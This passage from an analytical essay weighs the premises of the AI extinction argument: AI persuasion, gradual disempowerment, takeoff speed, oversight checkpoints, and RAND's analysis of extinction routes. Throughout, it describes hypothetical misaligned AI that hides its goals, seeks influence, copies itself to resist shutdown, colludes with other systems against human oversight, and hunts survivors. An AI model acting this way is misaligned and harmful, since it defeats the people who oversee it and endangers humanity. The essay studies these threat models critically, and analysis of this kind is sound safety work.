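The experiments are strong evidence that AI can shift opinions in a text chat, but weak evidence that it could recruit conspirators. Changing your mind about a policy carries no risk, and you lose very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. If you helped a machine take over a power station, you could lose your job or your freedom, and you would have to keep it secret from your family for years. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study and were talking to strangers.

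But a system might need to persuade only a few unusual people rather than the average person. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help it for years. If it approached a million people, it would find about 100 accomplices. But if one in a thousand of the others reported the approach, there would be about 1,000 reports, or ten for every accomplice. To stay secret, the system would have to choose its targets carefully, perhaps by talking to people about other things first. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and a persuasive effect that fades after one conversation might last if the conversations continued.

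A superintelligence could also get help from people who don't know what they are helping with. Most of the workers who enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. A superintelligence with money could do the same by ordering parts from one firm and paying another to assemble them. But Oak Ridge had fences, guards and a government that told people not to ask questions, and one of the project's physicists, Klaus Fuchs, still spied for the Soviet Union. A secret employer would have much less protection against discovery, unless it already ran a legitimate business with a reason to buy those parts.

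### What if people hand over control?

The third way to gain control is to be useful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described two versions of this in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*.

In the first, people use AI to improve whatever they can measure, which is often different from what they want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and get more people to say they feel safe. At first, the AI would do this by preventing crime. Later, it might suppress complaints and hide the force's failures instead, if that were easier. People could correct such problems for a while, but as AI systems did more of society's thinking, it would become harder for people to understand what was going wrong or do anything about it.

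In Christiano's second version, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as this gets them more responsibility. Then a crisis, such as a war, causes many of them to fail or turn against people at about the same time, and people depend on them too heavily to recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* begins with the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. Kulveit and colleagues think it is partly because people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to do the work. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that didn't need human workers.

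You can buy a cup of coffee in most towns because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid and you have money, probably from a job. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. If AI does the work instead, most of that income no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what those workers used to buy.

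Each firm would have good reasons to hand work and decisions to AI. An AI worker can be copied in minutes, while a person takes years to train and is entitled to a minimum wage. A firm that insisted on having people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Students would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, so firms that still wanted to hire people would find fewer with those skills. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before the last jobs disappear. If that is right, people couldn't tell from their pay that this was coming until late in the process.

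Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers have to build schools if they need educated workers, and they often have to offer rights in return for soldiers and taxes. Even a dictator depends on others to carry out orders. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, and used AI to run its offices and army, could ignore its citizens with few consequences.

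Countries with a lot of oil offer a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on taxing its citizens. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa, per person, after companies found oil there in the 1990s. Its government could fund itself from oil, and much of the population stayed poor. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it is still a democracy with generous public services. This suggests that such institutions can survive the change. Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and defend its borders, though, so it is limited evidence about a state that doesn't need people for anything.

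Culture is the least obvious of the three. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief without being harmed by it. They could also test messages on people much faster than people learn to resist the ones that work.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. For example, a company that grew rich by replacing its workers could spend some of the money lobbying for looser rules and advertising to make replacing workers popular.

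### Owners, regulators and voters

One objection is that AI systems will belong to people. If a company replaces all its workers with AI, the profits go to its shareholders, who can spend them as they like. They can also tell the company to stop.

This would help people who own a lot of shares, but most people own few or none. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that governments could redistribute the profits, for instance through a basic income, and that people might live well as a result. But they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Owners might also lose control of what they own. Shareholders already find it hard to tell whether a human chief executive is doing a good job, and it would be much harder if the executive were an AI making thousands of decisions a second.

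Owners might not want to hand over that much control. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways. That preference would slow the handover, particularly in jobs where mistakes are expensive, but it wouldn't protect an owner from a system that behaved predictably for years and then stopped. In another of Grace's examples, an AI built only to maximise a company's revenue serves the company well for some time, then uses the influence it has gained in ways that openly harm society.

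A second objection is that governments would regulate AI before it took over so much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a reason they might not do so in time. They think AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while human thinking and official procedures stay as slow as they are now. If the last hundred years had gone ten times as fast, the Manhattan Project would have taken about three months, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

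But slow procedures can also delay the handover. A hospital can't let an AI perform surgery until a regulator approves it, no matter how good the AI is. Rules like this can keep people in control even when regulators are slow, but most office work has no such rule, so regulators would have to act quickly there.

Voters could also demand that people stay in charge, and they sometimes reject technologies that work. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while they still produced electricity. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies that gain from automation would use their wealth to influence elections and public opinion. The experiments on persuasion suggest that these companies would have good tools for doing so.

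Competition between countries is a stronger reason to doubt that voters can keep people in charge. Germany could close its reactors because it had other sources of electricity, including its neighbours, but a country that kept AI out of its army would be relying on its enemies to do the same. So voters can probably keep people in charge of schools and courts for a long time, if they care enough, but they will find this much harder in weapons, cybersecurity and finance, the areas that matter most for a takeover.

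### A route with few obstacles

A system that people put in charge doesn't need rights, property or a body of its own. If an AI manages a company's money, the company's lawyers will defend the account for it. If it needs machines, the company can buy robots. It doesn't have to hide, because it is doing what its owners asked.

An owner who gives an AI control can still take it back, but this gets harder with time. Many banks still run programs written in COBOL, a computer language from 1959, because replacing them is expensive and risky. Replacing an AI that ran a whole bank, after the staff who understood the work had retired, would be far riskier.

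The main disadvantage of waiting to be given power, for a misaligned system, is that developers replace their models often. The system a company trusts this year may be gone long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory, so it would need its successors to share its goals, or at least to help it. In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents try to arrange this by recruiting each new model and shaping its goals. If they fail, power still passes from people to AI systems, but the systems that get it may have quite different goals from the ones that waited.

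The access premise is therefore easiest to defend on this route, which doesn't require I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. But controlling the economy falls far short of killing everyone. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of its income falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. People would be five times as rich but have almost no influence over what the economy was for. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment.

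The paper uses "absolute disempowerment" for a worse case, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. This could happen even in the same booming economy. If AI companies' demand for land and energy made food twenty times as expensive, people with five times the income could buy only a quarter as much food. Many of the poorest would starve, unless they had their own land or a government that fed them.

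Even this would not necessarily kill everyone, since the rich could still buy food at the higher price. Kulveit and colleagues say only that their process could plausibly lead to extinction, and they compare people to groups that survived. They compare people's place in a future culture to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, who still make art and pass on their traditions but have little influence over the countries they live in. They also compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which have no say in how they live. But farmers keep about 1.5 billion cattle because the animals are worth money, and people who were worth nothing to the economy would have to survive for some other reason.

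## Would people or other AI systems stop it in time?

To stop a hostile superintelligence, people would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and act before the system became too strong. They would have a good chance if its rise took ten years and almost none if it took a weekend, so much of the disagreement about this premise is about speed. "Takeoff" is the usual word for the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

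### Why the classic argument needed a fast takeoff

In the scenarios Yudkowsky described in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014, one system improves itself so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone can react. The blog essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "AI monotheism" for the belief that whoever builds such a system first can lock in the lead forever. On this view, even rivals who are only slightly behind lose everything, because the leader outgrows and then cripples them.

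A short head start is decisive only if growth is very fast. Suppose two systems follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent more capable, which probably wouldn't decide a war. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. A fast takeoff also removes the warning, since a week before the end the system might look like any other research project.

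### Hanson's many rivals

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Hanson expects many organisations to share ideas and AI to improve across the whole economy, so that no single project leaves the rest behind.

Hanson still expects enormous change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He points out that past growth has been fairly steady because each innovation is usually tiny compared with the world economy.

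Grace also doubts that self-improvement has to be sudden. Technology has helped to improve technology for centuries without an explosion, so anyone who predicts one has to show that the feedback loop in AI is fast. If it is slow, people might spend decades dealing with AI systems' small attempts to grab power before those systems do most of the world's thinking. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any country's lead in AI short-lived.

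These are good reasons to doubt that one project will suddenly outgrow the world, but having many rivals doesn't by itself keep people safe. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* accepts Hanson's picture for the sake of argument and points out that keeping people alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources. It compares people to the nomads whom farmers displaced by force without needing to unite under one ruler.

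The researcher Kaj Sotala thinks the classic argument assumes a larger AI advantage than it needs to. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI with this smaller advantage might launch a plan too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without ever controlling the world.

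An AI might also have a reason to act early. If stronger systems are on the way, it may turn against its makers just to gain enough independence to survive its rivals. So if there are many AI systems, there could be more attacks, but by weaker systems.

Sotala's point strengthens the case for catastrophe much more than the case for extinction. An attack that killed 500 million people would leave more than seven billion, who would then know what they were dealing with. To cause extinction, the attack would have to destroy their ability to respond, or the attacker would have to keep growing faster than they could recover. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes one way this could happen. After people had gradually given an AI a lot of power, it might find a way to make itself far more capable, so a slow takeoff could end in a fast one.

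### Is AI research speeding itself up?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback would have to be to set off I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. They show that machines able to design better machines might not set one off, because each discovery may be harder to find than the last.

Their model measures progress by the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system to a given standard. By one simple measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. They then ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency rises by 1 percent, a kind of ratio economists call an elasticity.

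The model's total elasticity is the sum of two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on the next ones. The second is a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of its two steps.

For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.8 percent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If AI became twice as useful in research, so that a 1 percent gain in capability raised the flow of improvements by 1.6 percent, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2. The table shows how this would change the doubling time if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same.

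| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates without any extra people or computers. If it stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity would probably change before then, because the loop could run short of human judgement, good data or computers for experiments.

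They estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9 percent per point. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, compared with four times for a 15 percent gain. They conclude that AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough to sustain acceleration, but the effect seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out reaching that threshold in the near future.

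Below the threshold, governments could slow AI down by preventing companies from adding chips and staff, because progress would lose speed without them. Above it, that wouldn't be enough, and governments would have to take away computers that companies already had.

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If that 26 percent took no time at all and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35 percent faster. Claude may speed up the rest too, so the true gain could be larger. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating greater AI participation as proof of a sustained process, because a better component doesn't always make a system better at research.

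The companies have the missing numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances come from AI. Without these numbers, outsiders might not learn that the loop had passed the threshold until afterward. The loop might also improve AI mainly at AI research and do much less for the abilities a takeover would require, such as strategy and persuasion.

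### How long would a warning last?

The numbers in this example are invented, and treating capability as a single measure is a simplification. Suppose the first clear warning comes when a system has one-sixteenth of the capability it needs to be unstoppable, so its capability still has to double four times. Suppose also that governments need 18 months to agree on a response and carry it out.

| Capability doubles every | From warning to point of no return | Time to spare |
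|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 48 months | 30 months |
| 9 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | None: 6 months too late |
| 1 month | 4 months | None: 14 months too late |

Acceleration during the warning period shortens it. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, four doublings take about 15 months instead of 24. Governments that had expected to finish in 18 months, with six months to spare, would be about three months late.

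An earlier warning or a quicker response can compensate for a fast takeoff. If people noticed the danger two doublings sooner, a three-month doubling time would give them 18 months, which is as long as they need. If governments had agreed in advance on what to do and could act within a month, even a one-month doubling time would leave three months to spare. So a fast takeoff is strong evidence for this premise only if people are also slow or unprepared.

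### Checkpoints

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out, and then turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn remarks like this into a formal argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints:

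- building it
- giving up control of the resources it runs on
- automating the whole economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- losing the ability to shut it down

People have an opportunity to intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions, but they might not make them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the first checkpoint is enough. He argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one, but we have assumed that somebody already has. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help much, because a superintelligence could hack into military networks instead of waiting for permission. It could also store copies of itself in many places and tie itself so closely to banks and power grids that shutting it down would cause chaos.

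This is a good reply to anyone who expects the system to ask permission before it acts. It is weaker on the automated economy, because a system can't hack robots that don't exist yet, and hidden copies of it are of little use without computers to run on.

Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising but see two obstacles. Developers may not realise that they are about to build something dangerous, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the tools for explaining a model's behaviour can mislead. They may also refuse to stop while their competitors continue. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. But that call came before anything had gone badly wrong, so the response is weak evidence of what companies would do after a disaster.

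Hugging Face's quick response to the July attack is a little more encouraging, but removing intruders from its own servers was an easy decision. Shutting down a system that runs hospitals and payrolls would be harder, because the shutdown would certainly do harm, while the harm it was meant to prevent might never come. The people making the decision might also have a very persuasive AI telling them not to do it.

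If a developer's own government didn't stop it, a rival government might. States have sometimes started wars to keep an enemy from becoming too powerful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would do so over AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to attack the other's data centres over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then it might be too late to stop the AI, and the attack could start a nuclear war.

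They also think people's only chance to stop such a system would come before it became superintelligent, which gives both sides another reason to strike first.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and they describe four "survival stories". The table gives an objection to each. The objection to the oversight story follows from their choice to consider the next few thousand years.

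| Story | Why people survive | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Fairly weak AI might still cause extinction over hundreds of years |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | A country that ignores the ban could grow much faster than the rest |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Their goals may conflict with ours, and power helps with most goals |
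| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | It has to keep working for thousands of years |

The two plateaus are ruled out once a superintelligence exists, but the debate about a ban also bears on whether people would shut it down. Cappelen and colleagues suggest "accident leveraging", being ready to push for a ban as soon as an AI accident frightens people. Critics Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose using the anger of workers who lose their jobs to rapid automation.

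Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that workers' anger about automation has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them, as happened with the textile workers known as Luddites. One exception they mention is New Jersey, which still doesn't let drivers pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States also have little influence over policy in China. And automation gets harder to reverse as it spreads, so the same automation that made people want a ban could also make one impractical.

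The long-run success of oversight depends a lot on whether the overseers improve. If they have a 99.9 percent chance of success each year, their chance of succeeding for 3,000 years in a row is about 5 percent. But if their annual risk of failure starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, their chance of never failing is about 82 percent.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes the objections to the alignment story. As Cappelen and colleagues define it, this story requires only that destroying humanity doesn't serve the AI systems' goals, so a system could be misaligned in our sense and still leave people alive. Svarc observes that states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, yet we don't conclude that any sufficiently powerful state would destroy humanity. Anyone who predicted that would have to explain how and why it would happen.

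Svarc makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he is always better off with more. Even if power is useful, the conclusion that humanity will be destroyed needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is the best plan even when it destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in their paper.

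Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree with much of this but think the comparison with states overlooks deterrence. States often keep the peace because each can hurt the other, and people may have no way to hurt a superintelligence. That is a serious difference, but not all peace depends on deterrence. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, partly because other countries would object if a neighbour seized it. People who can't deter a superintelligence might survive in the same way if other AI systems objected.

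### Which side would other AI systems take?

Leonard Dung suggested another survival story, in which aligned AI systems stop the misaligned ones so that people don't have to. Cappelen and colleagues accept it as a fifth story and offer a simple model of why many systems might be safer than one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of turning out aligned. If there is one system, people have a 20 percent chance of surviving. If there are a thousand, about 200 will be aligned, and if they bargain with the others instead of fighting, they might get a fifth of the world's resources and use them to protect people. Most people would prefer that to a 20 percent chance of getting everything.

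In the model, each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If every developer uses similar training methods, a flaw in those methods could affect all thousand systems at once, and having many systems would then give no protection. Cappelen and colleagues add that the systems may fight instead of bargaining, that the misaligned ones may find it easy to destroy humanity whatever the others do, and that making a system safe may also make it weaker.

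Even a misaligned system might defend people for selfish reasons. If its plans depend on a working economy, it has a reason to stop a rival from releasing a plague. But this protection is unreliable, because the system might have no reason to defend people once machines could do their work.

Other AI systems might stay out of the fight. An AI that cares only about designing bridges gains nothing by risking damage in someone else's war, and it may be willing to work for whoever wins. Sweden stayed neutral in the Second World War and sold Germany iron ore for most of it. The AI systems' neutrality would hurt people badly if they had been relying on those systems to guard their networks.

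The third possibility is that the AI systems collude. Misaligned systems with otherwise very different goals could share the goal of ending people's ability to switch them off, and then divide up what people own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face quickly began working together, but most of them were copies of one model taking the same test, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether an Anthropic system would conspire with one from OpenAI.

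Conspirators also have to trust each other. People could promise a reward, such as a guarantee against deletion, to any system that exposed a plot. If ten systems knew about the plot and each independently had a 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 97 percent. Ten copies of the same system might all make the same choice, so the offer works best if people use systems from different developers.

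Other AI systems are more likely to save people by reporting a plot early than by fighting a superintelligence later. One honest system is enough to raise the alarm, while defeating a superintelligence would take many strong ones. A report would help only if people believed it and could still act on it.

### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace compares AI to corporations by substituting "corporation" for "AI" throughout the argument for existential risk from AI. The same reasoning would imply that corporations will take control of the future, but people generally manage to contain the trouble corporations cause.

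Grace doesn't treat this as a refutation. A defender of the argument could reply that corporations aren't clever enough, that they don't pursue their goals consistently enough, or that they are made of people, who can hold them back. But the defender then has to add whichever of these the argument relies on as a premise, and show that AI is different.

The last reply is the best of the three, as the history of the British East India Company shows. The company came to rule much of India with its own army, so a corporation can conquer people. But most of its soldiers were Indian, and many of them rebelled in 1857. The British government took over its territories the following year. Every corporation depends on staff who might refuse an order, leave or talk to the police, but an AI with enough robots would not need human staff.

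Until it has those robots, though, an AI needs people to carry out much of its plan. Some of them would refuse to help poison a city's water, and others would report what they had seen. If the AI hid its purpose, fewer people would refuse, but it would have to avoid any order that made the purpose obvious.

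## Is there a way to kill every human being?

About 8.2 billion people live on Earth, including some on remote islands, in submarines and at research stations in Antarctica. The lethality premise is that some means available to a superintelligence would kill all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart, in very different circumstances, and some of them might adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would survive by hiding, recovering or living too far away.

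### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND looked for a way AI could kill every human being. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which a single convincing scenario would disprove. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains the reasoning behind the hypothesis, which is that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have.

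The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only complete extinction as success. They worked out how an AI might exploit each of three dangers: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

RAND found that nuclear war would fall short of killing everyone. The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer says that even if an AI launched them all, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and they couldn't contaminate all the world's farmland. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, reports one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Other modellers expect much less soot and a milder outcome, but even the higher estimate leaves up to three billion survivors. RAND's finding applies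 only to today's warheads. An AI that ran the world's factories could build more, but by then it would have little need for them.

Vermeer thinks a pandemic is a plausible extinction threat and that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. The report was more cautious. In a passage quoted by The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers say they couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

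Climate change gave the most surprising result. Some gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The total mass needed is less than the plastic people make in a year, but an AI would still have to hide a huge industry from international monitoring, and the researchers found it unclear what an AI would contribute. Vermeer thinks that people could survive ordinary warming, even if an AI sped it up, by moving towards the poles. *Climate Endgame*, a paper by climate researchers, is less reassuring and calls extinction from climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic".

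According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

The last three roughly match the premises about access, failed opposition and self-sufficiency. The first is stricter than the motive premise, which doesn't require an intent to kill. Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three dangers the team chose, but it doesn't rule out other accidents.

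### How many survivors are enough?

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 820,000, roughly 200 times as many as a group of 4,000. The table shows how many people would survive at different death rates, both worldwide and in a city of a million if the deaths were evenly spread.

| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of a million |
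|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 82 million | 10,000 |
| 99.9 percent | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 | 100 |
| 99.999 percent | 82,000 | 10 |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 | 1 |
| 99.99999 percent | 820 | Probably none |

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether the survivors of such a catastrophe would die out within about a generation. She thinks 800,000 survivors would be fairly unlikely to die out, even if the catastrophe also destroyed most infrastructure and disrupted the climate for several years. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not at some number of survivors between 80,000 and 8,000.

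That is well above the smallest population that could keep enough genetic diversity, which she puts at between 100 and 1,000 people. Even a smaller population might recover, though with more inherited disease. She cites research suggesting that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Her threshold for extinction is higher because survivors would also face failed harvests, storms and disease.

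At first, survivors could live on the food and fuel that everyone else left behind. They would then have to feed themselves, and people are often bad at this in unfamiliar places. More than a hundred men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived by hunting for thousands of years. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already grow their own food.

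Rodriguez's estimates leave out a second catastrophe. The RAND researchers warn that a small, weakened population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so humanity could survive the first and still die out. An AI that was still trying to kill people would be an especially dangerous second disaster.

### Reaching the last survivors

The average death rate is a poor guide to where the survivors are. Suppose two diseases each kill 99.99 percent of people. One spreads everywhere and spares one person in 10,000 at random, so the survivors have to find each other among abandoned cities. The other kills everyone except the 820,000 inhabitants of an island it never reaches. The islanders still have their farms, families and doctors, so their prospects are much better.

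*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) expresses the probability of extinction from a given danger as *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If *c* and *g* are both 50 percent and *e* is 1 percent, the probability of extinction is 1 in 400.

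To raise *e*, a catastrophe has to get to people who are hard to reach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways it could kill everyone directly. It could affect everywhere that people might live, as a deadly burst of gamma rays would. People could carry it with them, like a disease. Or someone or something could deliberately hunt them down. They put an AI that kills people to prevent interference in this last group. Unlike an asteroid, an AI could respond to people's survival plans. A catastrophe could also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment or by destroying abilities that people need for long-term survival.

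The influenza pandemic of 1918 shows how much isolation can help. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* concludes that strict ship quarantines appear to have delayed the disease or kept it out in at least four places, including American Samoa. In neighbouring Western Samoa, about 22 percent of the population died, according to *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic*. Isolated people can be unusually vulnerable once a disease gets in, so an island's safety depends on its quarantine never failing, which is much harder to ensure against an enemy trying to break it.

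Humanity is also more likely to survive if the remaining people live in many separate groups. Rodriguez imagines eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 percent chance of being wiped out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in eight groups of a million, each facing the same odds, that chance is 92 percent.

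Independence is a poor assumption for an intelligent enemy, though it is a reasonable one for droughts, since a drought in Peru doesn't cause one in Mongolia. An AI that had learned to find survivors in Peru could use the same methods in Mongolia and keep looking. If it found and killed half the remaining groups every year, about one of 800 groups would be left after ten years. But it would need working machines for all that time, after most of the economy that maintained them had collapsed.

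*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places would cope best with nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and other global catastrophes, and found no place that was resilient against all of them. Australia did best, but it too depends on trade. The findings concern catastrophes that might kill a tenth of humanity, not an enemy searching for the last survivors. But they suggest why a combination of attacks would be more dangerous than any one of them, since a place that can keep out a disease might still starve if sunlight were blocked. The RAND researchers expect a capable enemy to combine methods for the same reason. A pathogen wouldn't have to kill more than 99 percent of people if another weapon then killed the survivors.

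### How likely do researchers think extinction is?

Natural disasters seem very unlikely to end the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The estimate is based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but those peoples have living descendants.

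Estimates for human-made dangers are higher and much less certain. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, including about 1 in 10 for misaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists his figures for nuclear war and climate change as about 1 in 1,000 each. Ord intends these numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks they involve some guesswork. David Thorstad considers the pandemic figure too high, and the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though they don't rule it out.

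Ord's estimate for AI doesn't show whether a superintelligence could kill everyone, because it also depends on his views about whether anyone will build one and what goals it would have, and because it includes existential catastrophes that leave people alive. The lower figures for nuclear war and climate change are better evidence about lethality, but they mostly cover disasters in which nobody is trying to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that total extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several of these dangers combined.

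### Conquest first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, thinks that RAND used the wrong threshold, because an AI could win control without first being able to kill everyone. Conquerors rarely win by killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, soon surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01 percent of the country's population. An AI could similarly win control by showing that resistance was hopeless. It could then kill everyone by any method, even one that took centuries, because nobody would be able to stop it.

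A hostile AI might be able to cause human extinction without a weapon, by reducing births. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, because people would still be alive and might find a remedy. But people would have little chance of finding one if the AI controlled every laboratory and hospital.

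This is a good answer to RAND's point about dispersal. Isolated groups are hard to kill in a sudden attack, but an AI with permanent control of the planet could find them eventually. The German occupation of the Netherlands shows both how much control makes possible and how hard it is to reach everyone. The occupiers and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, but thousands survived in hiding, many because other people risked their lives to shelter them. The occupation ended after five years, whereas an AI that had beaten all its opponents would have no such time limit, and might have no human collaborators who could have qualms.

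The reply makes killing everyone depend on conquest, however, so pointing to a deadly pathogen is no longer enough. Anyone who uses the reply needs a strong case that the AI could take control of armies, industries and rival AI systems, and keep it despite opposition for as long as the killing took.

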